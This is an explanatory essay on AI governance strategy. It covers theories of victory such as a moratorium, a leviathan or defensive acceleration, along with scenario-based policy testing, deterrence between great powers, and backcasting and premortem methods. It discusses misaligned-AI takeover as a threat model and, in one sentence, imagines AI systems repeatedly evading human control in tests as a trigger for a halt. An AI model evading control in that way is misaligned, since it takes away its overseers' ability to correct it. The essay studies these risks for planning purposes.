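Changing only the third belief makes Yudkowsky's proposal more attractive. If moral truth exists and a superintelligence can find it, a universe of independent communities will contain many that are badly wrong. But the planner would also need a way to recognise that truth. Norman favours pluralism partly because no such check exists, and partly because waiting too long loses time, but spreading the wrong values may be irreversible. Evidence that defensive technology won't be ready in time would change Norman's mind.

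The dispute between Buterin and the critics of d/acc suggests that people's strategies also depend on a fourth belief, about how much time is left. Two people who agree on all three of Norman's questions could disagree about this, so one might build air filters while the other campaigns for a pause.

### Tools for getting there

Most of these visions skip the transition, which Norman considers the most actionable part because choices made then will determine which futures remain possible. In *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes*, an organiser was even bleaker, writing that the best available plan seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Drexler's informal talks, Buterin's emergency brake and Foresight's dated pathways partly address the transition.

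Since nobody knows which vision is right, Norman recommends work that would help with nearly all of them. The leading candidate is technology that helps people reason, forecast, negotiate and keep agreements. Countries would need it to share abundance without fighting, communities to live side by side, and humans to negotiate a bargain with AIs. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* also lists AI for reasoning, coordination and decision-making among its priorities.

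Laine and Hinder describe how AI simulations and negotiators might prevent a war. Countries often fight because they disagree about who would win. If two countries trusted the same AI simulations, they could see the likely result in advance, and their AI negotiators could search for a settlement that both preferred to fighting. The agreement would still need enforcement, and each country would have to reveal enough about its forces to make the simulations accurate.

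Coordination could also help people pay for things they all value a little. Suppose each of 10,000 people values a dollar spent on ending factory farming at a thousandth of a dollar spent on themselves. None of them will give alone. But if they all agree to give a dollar, each one loses a dollar and gains what they value at 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 dollars. One person who owned all 10,000 dollars would have nobody to make the deal with and might keep everything. For this reason, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* tentatively favours spreading power widely while improving people's ability to cooperate.

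These tools would also help a small group planning to seize power. Millions of people have more trouble coordinating than a dozen conspirators do, so the public may have more to gain from the tools, but only if it gets them in time.

### A proposal from democratic practice

Norman acknowledges that the survey draws almost entirely on AI safety, effective altruism, the rationalist community and analytic philosophy, and suggests looking at religious and non-Western thought. Some hopeful scenarios from outside these circles make different assumptions about the technology. For example, *AI in 2035* assumes no fundamental leaps towards AGI. Without such leaps, most of the problems that the other visions address would not arise.

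*Plurality* (2024) is a more developed alternative, which Norman mentions only in a footnote. Economist Glen Weyl, Taiwan's first digital minister Audrey Tang and a large group of online collaborators wrote it, drawing on Taiwan's experience with digital democracy. Weyl and Tang want technology that helps people who differ deeply to work together, and they see those differences as a source of progress. They reject both a future in which AI runs the economy and everyone receives an income, and one in which markets and cryptography replace government. The two communities still overlap, since Weyl also advised Foresight on its d/acc scenario.

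One of their main examples is a dispute over Uber in 2015. Taiwanese volunteers and officials used a program called Polis, in which people posted short statements and voted on other people's, but could not reply to them. The software grouped participants by how they voted and highlighted statements that had support in every group. Supporters of Uber and of the taxi drivers agreed on several points about safety and service quality, and the government drew on the results when it wrote new rules.

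Another of their methods is quadratic voting, in which casting n votes on one issue takes n² credits. With 100 credits, a person can cast 10 votes on a single issue or 5 votes on each of four. Three people who care only about one issue can outvote five who split their credits evenly across four, by 30 votes to 25. Like Yudkowsky's design, this gives weight to strong minority wishes, but people report how strong their wishes are instead of having an AI infer it.

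Plurality is a generator that addresses political division and the concentration of power in companies or governments. It has a better practical record than the other visions because people have already used parts of it to make real decisions. However, that record comes from disputes like the one over taxis, in a democracy whose officials wanted to listen. Plurality would do little to protect against a misaligned superintelligence, and AI could also flood such a system with fake participants.

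A deeper problem is that governments may stop listening to their citizens. Laine and Hinder point out that industrialisation happened to make a country's power depend on a large, educated and prosperous middle class, and that nobody knows what a country's power will depend on in an AI economy. If rulers no longer need people's work or taxes, citizens could use Polis to reach an agreement that nobody in power has any reason to act on.

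## How is a goal turned into a strategy that also answers the threats?

A vision of a good future becomes a strategy only when somebody explains how to reach it and how to survive the dangers on the way. Military planners call this explanation a theory of victory, which describes what winning would look like and the broad approach to getting there. In 2024, Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock of the research group Convergence Analysis argued that everyone working on AI governance should have a theory of victory and, where appropriate, make it public.

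One argument for starting from a goal is that a defence against one threat can make another worse. Suppose a government fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, so it allows only two companies to run the most capable models. Misuse becomes harder, but those two companies now hold enormous power. A planner who works through dangers one at a time can easily miss this, while one who starts from the outcome they want for the world has to deal with both problems together.

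Convergence Analysis compares the method to chess, where beginners find it easier to learn one solid arrangement of their pieces than to memorise every trap. The comparison makes the method seem a little more reliable than it is, because generations of players have tested those arrangements, while nobody has yet tested a strategy for guiding a civilisation through the arrival of superintelligence.

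### From an endgame to a theory of victory

Planners begin by describing an endgame, the lasting safe condition they want to reach. The endgame has to provide existential security, which Convergence Analysis defines as an expected time until failure of several hundred or several thousand years.

That standard is less strict than it sounds. If the risk is the same every year, an expected time to failure of 1,000 years means a 0.1 percent risk each year. The chance of failure within a century is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. If the expected time is 300 years, the chance is about 28 percent. Such an endgame might do as a temporary shelter while humanity plans something better, but few people would call the risk negligible.

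Like viatopia, an endgame must also leave options open. A world dictatorship with perfect surveillance would fail this test even if it kept the risk from AI close to zero for millennia.

Planners then add a path from the present to the endgame. The path must be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop work immediately and voluntarily. It must also consist of steps people can take, so it can't depend on AI research hitting an unforeseen technical barrier. One way to find these steps is backcasting, which works back from the desired future to what needs to be done now.

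Finally, planners check the theory of victory across scenarios, which combine different assumptions about unknowns such as when transformative AI will arrive, how fast it will improve after that and how hard it will be to control. A single plan is unlikely to work in every scenario, so Convergence Analysis expects a robust theory of victory to be a set of conditional plans, with, for example, one endgame and path if AI is hard to control and another if it is easy.

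### The nuclear proposals after 1945

Scientists and politicians faced a similar problem when nuclear weapons appeared. The physicist Niels Bohr tried to get the United States and the Soviet Union to reach an understanding that would prevent an arms race. President Roosevelt was interested at first, but deferred to Winston Churchill, whose meeting with Bohr went badly. Albert Einstein wanted a world government. Edward Teller, later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, also wanted one for a time.

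The American government made its own proposal, the Baruch Plan, in 1946. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says the plan would have had countries work with an International Atomic Development Authority that controlled atomic energy, managed nuclear materials and carried out inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

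Bertrand Russell also wanted central control of nuclear weapons, but proposed a very different path. Only the United States had the bomb until the Soviet test of 1949, and in 1945 Russell suggested that it use this temporary superiority to demand disarmament from every country that would not join it in a close military alliance. If this led to one or two wars, he expected them to be short. Einstein called the idea preventive war and thought it should be a last resort at best. Planners need to judge the endgame and the path separately, because people who want the same endgame may still disagree about whether to start a war for it.

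The two countries settled into mutual assured destruction, in which neither attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But this arrangement fails Convergence Analysis's test of lasting safety because it depends on every leader with nuclear weapons acting rationally.

ISS Africa's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* draws a more hopeful lesson. It points out that a country used nuclear weapons only when no other country had them, and that the superpowers negotiated limits after reaching parity. It estimates that China is about seven months behind the United States in AI, and considers this rough parity and therefore a likely foundation for AI governance. The nuclear history supports this only weakly, because it is a single case in which the two powers came close to war over Cuba in 1962 and built enormous arsenals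 before agreeing on limits. If two countries built superintelligence before agreeing on limits, and neither could control it, people might not survive to negotiate them.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect every possible path. Unlike a bomb, a misaligned superintelligence would have aims of its own and would threaten even the country that built it. If leaders believed this, even a selfish government would have a reason to stop. But AI can cure diseases and make money, so banning it would mean giving up far more. AI is also harder to contain than warheads because a thief can copy a trained model. Finally, AI can help people defend themselves, which a nuclear bomb can't do once another bomb is on its way.

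### Moratorium, leviathan or defence

Katzke and Justin Bullock examined three candidates: "moratorium, Leviathan, or defensive acceleration". This wording comes from BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a reading list for people learning about AI governance.

Under a moratorium, countries would agree to stop AI development above a certain level and would control the computing power needed to go further. This is a good endgame for as long as it holds. As under Aguirre's proposal for tool AI, people could use less powerful systems in the meantime and lift the ban later. A moratorium would be hard to keep in force, because any country that expects a decisive advantage from AI has a reason to cheat. International cooperation on nuclear weapons has a mixed record. Since the Cold War it has largely stopped their spread, with North Korea as the main exception, but the existing nuclear powers have not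 disarmed.

Enforcement would also get harder over time. One reader of the proposal argued that a permanent ban would eventually have to cover personal computers, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given capability requires. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and this number halves every year. After 10 years it would need about 100 chips, and after 17 years a single chip would be enough. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips, but they can't watch every home. A ban on large experiments might slow the improvement in algorithms, but it probably wouldn't stop it. A moratorium of 10 or 20 years, like the delay in *AI 2040*, is therefore much easier to imagine than a permanent one. But a temporary moratorium only delays the danger, so its supporters still need a plan for when it ends.

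Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* similarly lists a way to end a pause among the conditions for its success. Countries would need a way to resume building powerful AI safely, without upsetting the balance between them, and to share the benefits widely. They would also need a clear trigger for the pause, such as a serious warning incident. Progress would have to be slow enough for society to respond before a catastrophe, but fast enough that people noticed the danger instead of getting used to it.

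A leviathan, named after Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful state, is a single authority that uses well-controlled AI to stop anyone else from building dangerous systems. The first country to develop transformative AI might create it by force, as Russell wanted the United States to do with the atomic bomb, or several countries might set it up together. Either way, it would be powerful enough to enforce a moratorium, but it might also be powerful enough to stop anyone from correcting its designers' mistakes. Keeping people in charge of it would allow mistakes to be corrected, but a would-be dictator could then try to seize control of it.

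Convergence Analysis suggests that a leviathan isn't worth building if the chance that its AI has bad goals is higher than the chance that a moratorium would succeed without it. This wrongly compares the leviathan's chance of failure with the moratorium's chance of success. If the chance of bad goals is 30 percent and the chance of a successful moratorium is 20 percent, the rule rejects the leviathan even though it has a 70 percent chance of success.

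A better comparison would include what happens if the moratorium fails. If the world then still had a 50 percent chance of avoiding disaster, trying a moratorium would end well 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 percent of the time, less often than the leviathan would. If that chance were 70 percent, the total would be 76 percent, and the moratorium would be the better choice. Both calculations are too favourable to the leviathan because they leave out the risk that people would misuse it even if its AI worked perfectly.

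Buterin's defensive acceleration would count as an endgame if defence stayed ahead indefinitely. It would also keep options open, since people would postpone dangerous inventions only until the right defences existed. Governments could pay for defensive research and ban some offensive technologies. However, companies have no particular reason to favour defence, and it isn't always clear in advance which technologies are defensive. For example, a program that finds flaws in software helps defenders only if they use it before attackers do. If the plan requires countries to slow offensive AI together, it also has the same enforcement problem as the moratorium. Convergence Analysis thinks defensive acceleration may work better alongside another theory of victory than alone.

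### How the best strategy changes with the facts

A related analysis compares three strategies that resemble these theories of victory but focus more on policy over the next few years. In cooperative development, national and international rules help trustworthy developers stay ahead and use their systems to protect everyone else. In strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races to a dominant position. In a global moratorium, countries halt the most advanced AI development to gain time.

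The analysts asked how the choice depends on two unknowns. One is how hard alignment is, which ranges from current methods being sufficient to no method working at all. The other is how long it will take to build AI that can fully replace a human remote worker in any economically or scientifically relevant task. Their conclusions were roughly as follows:

| Time until such AI | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
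|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage, or perhaps a moratorium if very little time is left | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with much better oversight, or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

Cooperative development needs time because governments have to write laws, build institutions and learn from mistakes. If time is short but alignment is easy, the main danger is that powerful AI spreads to people who would misuse it, and a dominant project could prevent that. If alignment is very hard, it makes little difference who builds powerful AI first, because nobody could control it.

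This comparison assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the planner has no prior preference among them. In practice, the analysts expect governments to accept cooperative development most readily and a moratorium least readily. A planner who believes that strategic advantage would probably cause a world war may also reject that strategy, even where the table favours it.

The strategies also differ in how easily a government can abandon them. A government can move from cooperative development to a moratorium by gradually tightening the rules, or to strategic advantage if talks fail. A country that has raced for dominance will find it much harder to change course because it must win back its rivals' trust. Ending a moratorium is also dangerous, because developers could make a sudden leap if chips kept improving during the ban. These differences are a good reason to treat cooperative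 development as the default when there is enough time for it.

There may not be. Someone who accepts Jack Clark's 60 percent forecast for fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 will probably plan for the top row. That row doesn't include cooperative development, and its two remaining strategies are nearly opposite, since one speeds up the race and the other stops it. Choosing between them depends mostly on how hard alignment is, which is very uncertain.

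Critics objected that the comparison gives too little weight to the cost of misalignment. Its defenders agreed that misalignment is a very serious drawback of strategic advantage, but replied that all three strategies have enormous drawbacks. They recommend racing only if alignment is very likely to be easy or moderately hard and the country expects to win. They think the main question is whether centralised development under any actor would be better than letting powerful AI spread to malicious people.

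The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because planners don't know which column of the table applies to them. Suppose alignment has a 50 percent chance of being easy, a 30 percent chance of being moderately hard and a 20 percent chance of being very hard, and that a race would end in an AI takeover in 2, 20 and 90 percent of those cases respectively. The total chance of takeover is then 1 + 6 + 18 = 25 percent. Nearly three quarters of that risk comes from the least likely case, in which alignment is very hard. In the most likely case, alignment is easy, and the table favours racing if little time is left. Planners who consult the table only for that case will therefore underestimate the danger.

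### Nine visions and three risks

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, considers a wider range of approaches. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, describes nine strategic visions, or high-level views of how to get through the transition to powerful AI, and examines how each would deal with three risks: a takeover by misaligned AI, a war that grows out of competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. BlueDot explains that the visions differ in whether governments or private companies are in control, and in whether development is centralised or spread among many developers.

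Delaney and colleagues rate every vision separately on feasibility and on each of the three risks. The ratings are subjective, but separating them is useful because a vision can reduce one risk while increasing another. A single government project, for instance, could spend longer on safety tests because it would have no domestic competitors, but it would give a few people great power and might frighten rival countries into attacking. Having many private developers would spread power more widely but make it more likely that one of them was careless.

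Feasibility needs its own rating too, but planners can't simply multiply it by safety, because a failed attempt also changes the world. Failed treaty talks may leave countries roughly where they started, but a country that tries to race ahead of everyone else and fails may have started an arms race it can't stop.

As in Norman's survey, the choice of vision depends on uncertain facts. Delaney and colleagues call these cruxes, and their two examples are the pace of AI progress and how much AI will change the balance of power between countries. Ordinary regulation and competition may be safe enough if AI gives its owners only a modest military advantage. But if it gives them the power to disarm every rival, each country has a reason to stop the others from getting it first.

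Some strategists would make that fear the basis of a deterrence strategy. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews an argument by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers will use force to stop a rival from racing to superintelligence. They could launch cyberattacks on its data centres or bomb its power supplies. Supporters call this mutual assured AI malfunction and hope that the threat alone will keep everyone from trying. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* advises the United States against a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. The strategy is meant to stop any one country from dominating the others, but it accepts some risk of war. Each country would also have to know how close its rivals were to superintelligence, which would be difficult if progress came from a secret algorithm instead of a visible new data centre.

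### Which policies help under several visions?

Some policies are useful whichever vision turns out to be right. Delaney and colleagues found that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of their visions, while a larger American lead over China looks less valuable under visions that try to preserve a balance of power. The following table shows how useful these two policies and two others would be under four approaches, based on how each approach is supposed to work.

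| Policy | Moratorium | One dominant US project | Defensive acceleration | Balance of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better security at AI developers | Helps, because thieves can't use stolen models to get around the ban | Helps, because it protects the lead | Helps, because it keeps the strongest models from attackers | Mostly helps, but makes spying and sabotage harder |
| A larger US lead over China | Mixed: the US can afford to stop, but China may refuse to be frozen in second place | Helps, because the plan depends on it | Mixed: more time to build defences, but perhaps a faster race | Harms, because China has more reason to attack early |
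| International inspection of AI chips | Essential | Helps little and may restrict the project | Helps, because it reveals dangerous projects | Helps, because it shows that nobody is about to break away |
| Open release of the strongest models | Harms | Harms | Mixed: both defenders and attackers get them | Mixed: it evens out the countries but also arms terrorists |

Even improving security has a possible drawback. If peace depends on each country's ability to see and disable its rivals' most dangerous projects, perfect security would remove the deterrent. Planners could reduce this problem by concentrating on protection against criminals and terrorists, and by agreeing on inspections so that governments didn't need to spy.

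A larger lead over China is a much less reliable goal. Someone who supports it as a general safety measure has already chosen between visions, perhaps without realising it. Convergence Analysis hoped to expose this kind of hidden disagreement by asking people to state their theories of victory. If the disagreement stays hidden, one group may lobby for the lead while another tries to negotiate a treaty that the lead makes harder to reach.

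Convergence Analysis suggests raising public awareness of AI risk as a policy that could support several theories of victory. It would support them only if the public and its leaders draw the right conclusion, because a government that learns how powerful AI could become might decide either to regulate it or to build it first.

### Twenty policies for five futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, tests policies against possible futures instead of visions. CFG's *AI Preparedness* uses five scenarios:

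- **Plateau:** progress slows, and openly available models spread.
- **Big AI:** capabilities keep growing, and a few companies control them.
- **Arms Race:** rivalry between the United States and China pushes safety aside.
- **Diplomacy:** a serious incident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to negotiate safety standards and perhaps a pause.
- **Takeoff:** AI systems fully automate their own development and improve very quickly.

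CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* derives these scenarios from two variables, one of which is whether automated AI research leads to rapid growth in capabilities.

Evaluators rated more than 40 options for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the scenarios. They also stated how confident they were in recommending each one and chose their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty options that performed well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those with high confidence and many top-ten votes. It flagged an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw a serious downside to it in a particular scenario.

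| Aim | Selected policies |
|---|---|
| Build Europe's capacity | Unified capital markets; near-industry pay for government AI experts; special zones for computing centres; agile research agencies; one set of EU-wide business rules; tax systems that can survive job losses |
| Defend its digital independence | AI-powered cyber defence; research to make open models harder to misuse; a high-security data centre; a stronger position in semiconductors; AI tools and skills that support democracy; less dependence on others for energy, materials and security; a role for European industry as an essential AI supplier |
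| Lead on global rules | AI safety science; simpler digital regulation; partnerships with countries such as the UK, Canada and Japan; Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a global baseline; a "CERN for AI" for joint research; technology for verifying agreements; shared AI projects on problems such as climate and health |

The capital markets proposal shows how one policy can help in every scenario. European companies received only 6 percent of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups in 2023, partly because investors face different rules in 27 countries. In Big AI and Arms Race, more capital would help Europe compete. In Takeoff, Europe could mobilise resources quickly, and in Diplomacy it would have more to offer in negotiations. Even in Plateau, the money would help companies put existing AI to use.

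However, these benefits all concern Europe's strategic position. More money for advanced AI could strengthen Europe in an arms race while making the race more dangerous for everyone, so a planner who mainly fears an AI takeover might rate the same policy much lower. Whether a policy is robust depends on the goal as well as on the scenarios.

The evaluators rated the options individually, but CFG warns governments not to pick only the ones they like. A CERN for AI, for instance, would need the computing capacity that the special zones are supposed to provide. Such dependencies make the plan more fragile than the individual ratings suggest. Even if each of the six most urgent measures had an independent 80 percent chance of adoption, the chance of getting all six would be only about 26 percent (0.8⁶). One of the six, the unified capital market, has low political tractability and high difficulty.

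A test of this kind also tends to exclude insurance, meaning policies that help mainly in the worst cases. Suppose one policy does 4 units of good in every scenario, while another does 50 units in Takeoff and nothing in the other four. If Takeoff has a 10 percent chance, the second policy does more good on average (5 units against 4), but it would fail a test that requires good results in every scenario. An emergency system for shutting down dangerous AI might be such a policy. CFG acknowledges that its list favours robust and politically achievable measures over those that suit only one scenario. Governments could use the list as a foundation and add separate insurance against the worst cases.

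### When to commit to one vision

Convergence Analysis recommends policies that support several theories of victory when no single theory is clearly best. If there are few such policies, it suggests committing to one theory or a small group of compatible ones.

The choice depends on how likely a vision is to work and how much harm a wrong commitment would do. Suppose a foundation is thinking of spending all its money on a moratorium. If the conditions for one exist, this would do 10 units of good. If they don't, it would do 5 units of harm, perhaps by turning governments against milder rules. Spending the money on robust policies would do 4 units of good either way. If p is the chance that the conditions exist, committing is better when

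10p − 5(1 − p) > 4

which is true when p is above 60 percent.

If the foundation can learn more before choosing, it should be more cautious about committing. Suppose it could fund robust policies now and find out in two years whether the conditions exist. If they do, switching then would produce 8 units of good in total instead of 10. With p at 50 percent, waiting is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 units, while committing now is worth 2.5. The foundation should then commit immediately only if p is above about 82 percent. But if the opportunity for a moratorium will have passed in two years, waiting has no extra value and the threshold returns to 60 percent.

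Governments can reduce the harm from deciding late. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments avoid overregulation for now while quickly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they may need later. (This is Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, not Justin Bullock.) The recommendation is based on four assumptions: transformative AI might arrive within ten years; nobody knows what its capabilities, benefits and risks will be, or how best to manage them; a technology this important to national security will inevitably need some government oversight; and the necessary institutions take years to build, so governments can't wait until the technology exists. In a later article, Bullock (2026) adds that the same tools could help with unforeseen developments.

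The argument for building capacity is strong, and it applies to most of the visions in the table. A government that can inspect data centres and understand what it finds could enforce a moratorium, supervise a national project or run a system of liability. The advice to avoid strict rules in the meantime is more open to dispute, because it assumes that nothing irreversible will happen while the institutions are growing. If dangerous models might spread within two years, a government that waits has effectively chosen against a moratorium. A future leader could also use new legal powers to control AI for personal gain, so courts and legislatures would need to limit those powers from the start.

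Some visions also need a minimum amount of support before they do any good. For example, a treaty that leaves out one major AI power may achieve very little. Similarly, if an organisation splits 100 units of money equally among four strategies that each need at least 60 to succeed, all four fail. It should choose one, or find partners to fund the others. The field can support several visions even if each organisation specialises, as long as they don't undermine each other's plans.

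Before a government delays a commitment, it can decide what evidence would change its mind. It might agree to seek an international halt if AI systems repeatedly evade human control in tests, or if independent evaluators can no longer tell whether a new model is safe. It would need to prepare for that halt, including by securing the legal authority to stop training and a way to check that other countries had stopped too. Based on Parikh's conditions, the plan could also specify what evidence would allow development to resume.

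## How do planners work backwards from a desired future?

A government that has chosen a vision, and decided what evidence would change its mind, may still not know what to do next year. To find out, planners can use backcasting, which means starting from the desired future and tracing what it depends on back to decisions they can make now.

Backcasting grew out of arguments about energy in the 1970s. *Backcasting for a Sustainable Future* (Quist, 2007) describes how energy planners projected past growth in demand forward and called for large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to meet it. The energy analyst Amory Lovins suggested starting with a desirable energy system instead and looking for policies that would lead to it. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982). His *Futures under glass* (1990) applied it to environmental and development problems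 20 to 100 years ahead. Robinson wanted to compare how feasible different futures were and what each would require of society, not to produce blueprints.

### Forecasts and backcasts

A backcaster asks how a particular outcome could come about, but usually needs a forecast too. Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, planned for the Danish region of Zealand to run entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. They forecast that demand would rise from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 by 2050 if nobody intervened, but local renewable sources could supply only 129.

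Working back from the goal turned that gap into a requirement that demand stay well below 129 petajoules, since converting energy from one form to another wastes some of it. The researchers found that efficiency measures could bring demand down to 75, so energy saving became an essential part of the plan. They also made a value judgment that reduced the supply they could count on, ruling out imported crops and wood for fuel because growing these might damage land elsewhere.

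Karl Dreborg argued in *Essence of Backcasting* (1996) that backcasting is most useful when a problem is complex and persistent, current trends are part of the cause, market prices leave out some of the harm, and there is time to develop real alternatives. Forecasts based on those trends are unlikely to help planners find ways to break them. The distribution of income from AI meets most of Dreborg's conditions, but there may not be enough time to develop alternatives. Robinson's shortest horizon was 20 years, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher in less than two.

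### Sharing the income from AI

Robinson's method for working backwards from a desired future has six steps: determine the objectives, turn them into targets and constraints, describe the present system, identify outside factors, build the scenario and analyse its impacts. Suppose a government wants the income from AI to be broadly shared by 2040. The figures below are invented.

The planners first have to decide what "broadly" means. Their objective is for the poorest 90 percent of residents to receive at least as large a share of national income as they do today, with the constraint that the country must remain a democracy. "People" here means residents of one country, which leaves out most of the world.

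In the present system, national income is 100 units, of which 60 are wages and 40 go to the owners of capital, such as company shares. The poorest 90 percent receive three quarters of the wages and 30 percent of the capital income. That gives them 45 + 12 = 57 units, so the target is 57 percent of national income.

The main outside factor is what AI does to the economy. The planners assume that by 2040 it doubles national income to 200 units but leaves total wages at 60, so capital income rises to 140. Without a new policy, the poorest 90 percent would then receive 45 units in wages and 42 in capital income, or 87 in total. They would be richer than before, but their share would have fallen to 43.5 percent. They need 114 units to keep 57 percent, so the planners have to find a way to provide another 27.

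The planners now describe a 2040 in which this problem no longer exists. A public fund owns part of every company and pays each resident the same dividend. The poorest 90 percent receive 0.9 of every unit the fund pays out, compared with 0.3 of every unit that goes to private owners, so moving one unit of capital income into the fund gives them an extra 0.6. For them to gain 27 units, the fund must receive 27 ÷ 0.6 = 45 units a year, or 32 percent of all capital income. The public therefore owns about a third of the country's capital in the desired future.

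Next they work back from that fund. If companies give it new shares every year equal to 3.5 percent of the enlarged total, private owners keep 96.5 percent of their previous stake each time. After eleven yearly issues, from 2030 to 2040, the fund owns

1 − 0.965¹¹ ≈ 32.4 percent

It should own about 19 percent by the end of 2035, which gives later governments a way to check progress. Parliament has to pass the law by 2029. Before that, officials need a method for valuing companies not traded on a stock exchange, and a party has to win an election on this policy. If the first issue slips to 2035, the yearly rate has to rise to 6.3 percent.

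Finally, the planners test whether this is feasible. Paying the dividend looks manageable, because Alaska has paid its residents one from an oil-financed fund since 1982. Acquiring the shares looks much harder. Swedish trade unions proposed a similar transfer in the 1970s. The government introduced a far weaker version in 1984, and its successor abolished that version less than ten years later. If the planners conclude that voters won't accept public ownership of a third of the economy, they have to go back and make changes, such as building a smaller fund and raising the rest through taxes, or settling for a lower target.

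The assumption about wages also needs testing. If wages kept their 60 percent share of the doubled income, the country would meet its target without a fund. If wages fell to 20 units, the fund would need to own 42 percent. Kok (2011) combines backcasting with exploratory scenarios, which lets planners run this kind of check across several futures, as with the strategies discussed earlier.

### Assuming the plan has failed

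So far the planners have mostly looked for ways to succeed. They can use a premortem to look for threats in the same exercise. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique in a 2007 article for *Harvard Business Review*. The team imagines that its plan has failed completely, and each member writes down reasons for the failure before hearing anyone else's. Since everyone has to assume failure, a junior official who names a serious flaw is just doing what the exercise requires.

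For the public fund, the results might include these:

| What went wrong by 2040 | Possible change to the plan |
|---|---|
| AI took over most work in 2031, when the fund owned only 7 percent of capital | Pass an emergency tax in advance, to start if the wage share falls below a set level |
| AI companies moved their profits abroad | Agree on common rules with other countries before the first share issue |
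| A government used the fund's votes to control companies and silence its critics | Divide the fund among independent bodies, or give it shares without votes |
| A later government spent the money | Start paying dividends early, so that voters have a reason to defend the fund |
| Nobody could control the most capable AI systems | None within this plan, which depends on a separate one for AI safety |

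AI company profits are an especially serious problem for countries with no large AI companies. Much of their AI income might go abroad from the start, and their parliaments can't order a foreign company to hand over shares. For these countries, an international agreement may come first and the fund later.

The danger of political control comes from the plan itself, because a fund that prevents private owners from taking nearly all the income might help a government gain nearly all the power.

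In a premortem, the team may name a cause of failure that it can't do anything about, such as the loss of control over AI. That cause is still worth recording, because the finance ministry then knows that its plan relies on somebody else's work.

The evidence for premortems is encouraging but narrow. In experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989, people gave more reasons for an event presented as certain than for one presented as only possible. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins reported in 2010 that students who did a premortem on a university's flu plan lost more confidence in it than students who criticised it in the ordinary way. That effect could help some overconfident teams. But the additional reasons are not necessarily better, and neither study shows that plans succeed more often after a premortem.

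### Ten years after a Dutch programme

Backcasting has a longer record in public planning than premortems do, though few researchers have checked its results years later. Quist did so for three Dutch exercises. The best documented was part of the government's Sustainable Technology Development programme, which began in 1993 and looked for ways to meet people's needs around 2040 with a twentieth of the environmental burden.

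The project's vision was that attractive alternatives to meat would replace 40 percent of Dutch meat consumption by 2035, with 5 percent as a first milestone in 2005. Researchers started from 15 broad categories of protein food and narrowed them down to seven specific options. They estimated that these would put 10 to 30 times less strain on the environment than pork. The project ended with an agenda that covered consumer research, product development, better information for the public and measures to help the new industry grow while the meat industry shrank.

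A new research programme followed, bringing together nearly 50 people and 15 doctoral and postdoctoral projects, with about 3 million guilders from research councils, ministries and five companies. But three of the companies dropped out after takeovers or changes of strategy. A supermarket price war that began in 2003 made meat so cheap that another company postponed its product. The Ministry of Agriculture then decided that it had supported meat alternatives enough and could leave them to the market.

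Of the other two exercises, the one on combining farming with nature, recreation and water management also led to considerable further work, but the one on sustainable food in households led to very little. Even the two successful exercises had produced only niche activities after five to ten years, although Quist thinks these might lead to larger changes.

The successful projects seemed to benefit from senior people in the participating organisations who protected them, and from enthusiastic individuals who promoted the vision through their own networks. It also seemed to help when participants contributed money as well as time, and when key participants had real influence. Working with several visions at once, rather than one, seemed to hold a project back.

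These findings are useful, but they come from only three cases, with no comparable group that did not use backcasting. Research on meat alternatives might have grown without it. Quist had also worked on the meat project, so the evaluation drew on inside knowledge but was less independent.

### Several visions, or a legal duty

A single vision helps people act together, but somebody has to choose it. The Nature Futures Framework, which experts developed for IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, instead places a range of desirable futures inside a triangle. Its corners represent valuing nature for its own sake, for what it does for society, and as part of people's culture and identity.

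Suppose planners want to restore a forest. People near the first corner might keep visitors out, those near the second might plant trees where they reduce flooding, and those near the third might return the land to a community that has traditionally looked after it. The planners can look for measures that all three groups support, such as stopping illegal logging, before making the choices that divide them. So far, researchers have mainly used the framework to build scenarios and models and to run local workshops. It is a promising way to organise disagreement, but there is little evidence yet that it changes what governments do.

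Wales has gone further by writing goals into law. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 sets seven national goals, including a more equal and a more resilient Wales. Public bodies must set objectives that contribute to these goals, consider long-term effects and involve the people concerned. An independent commissioner advises them and reviews their work, but cannot overrule them.

In *So, What's Different?* (2020), the Auditor General for Wales found that public bodies were applying the Act, but not consistently. *No Time to Lose* (2025), from the same office, concluded that the Act was still not producing the system-wide change lawmakers had intended. Supporters often point to the government's 2019 decision to cancel a motorway around Newport, which the commissioner had opposed. The First Minister cited the cost as well as the environmental damage, so it is hard to say how much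 the Act influenced the decision. That same year, a High Court judge rejected an attempt to use the Act against a school closure, because its duties were too general for a court to enforce.

### Imagining a good 2045

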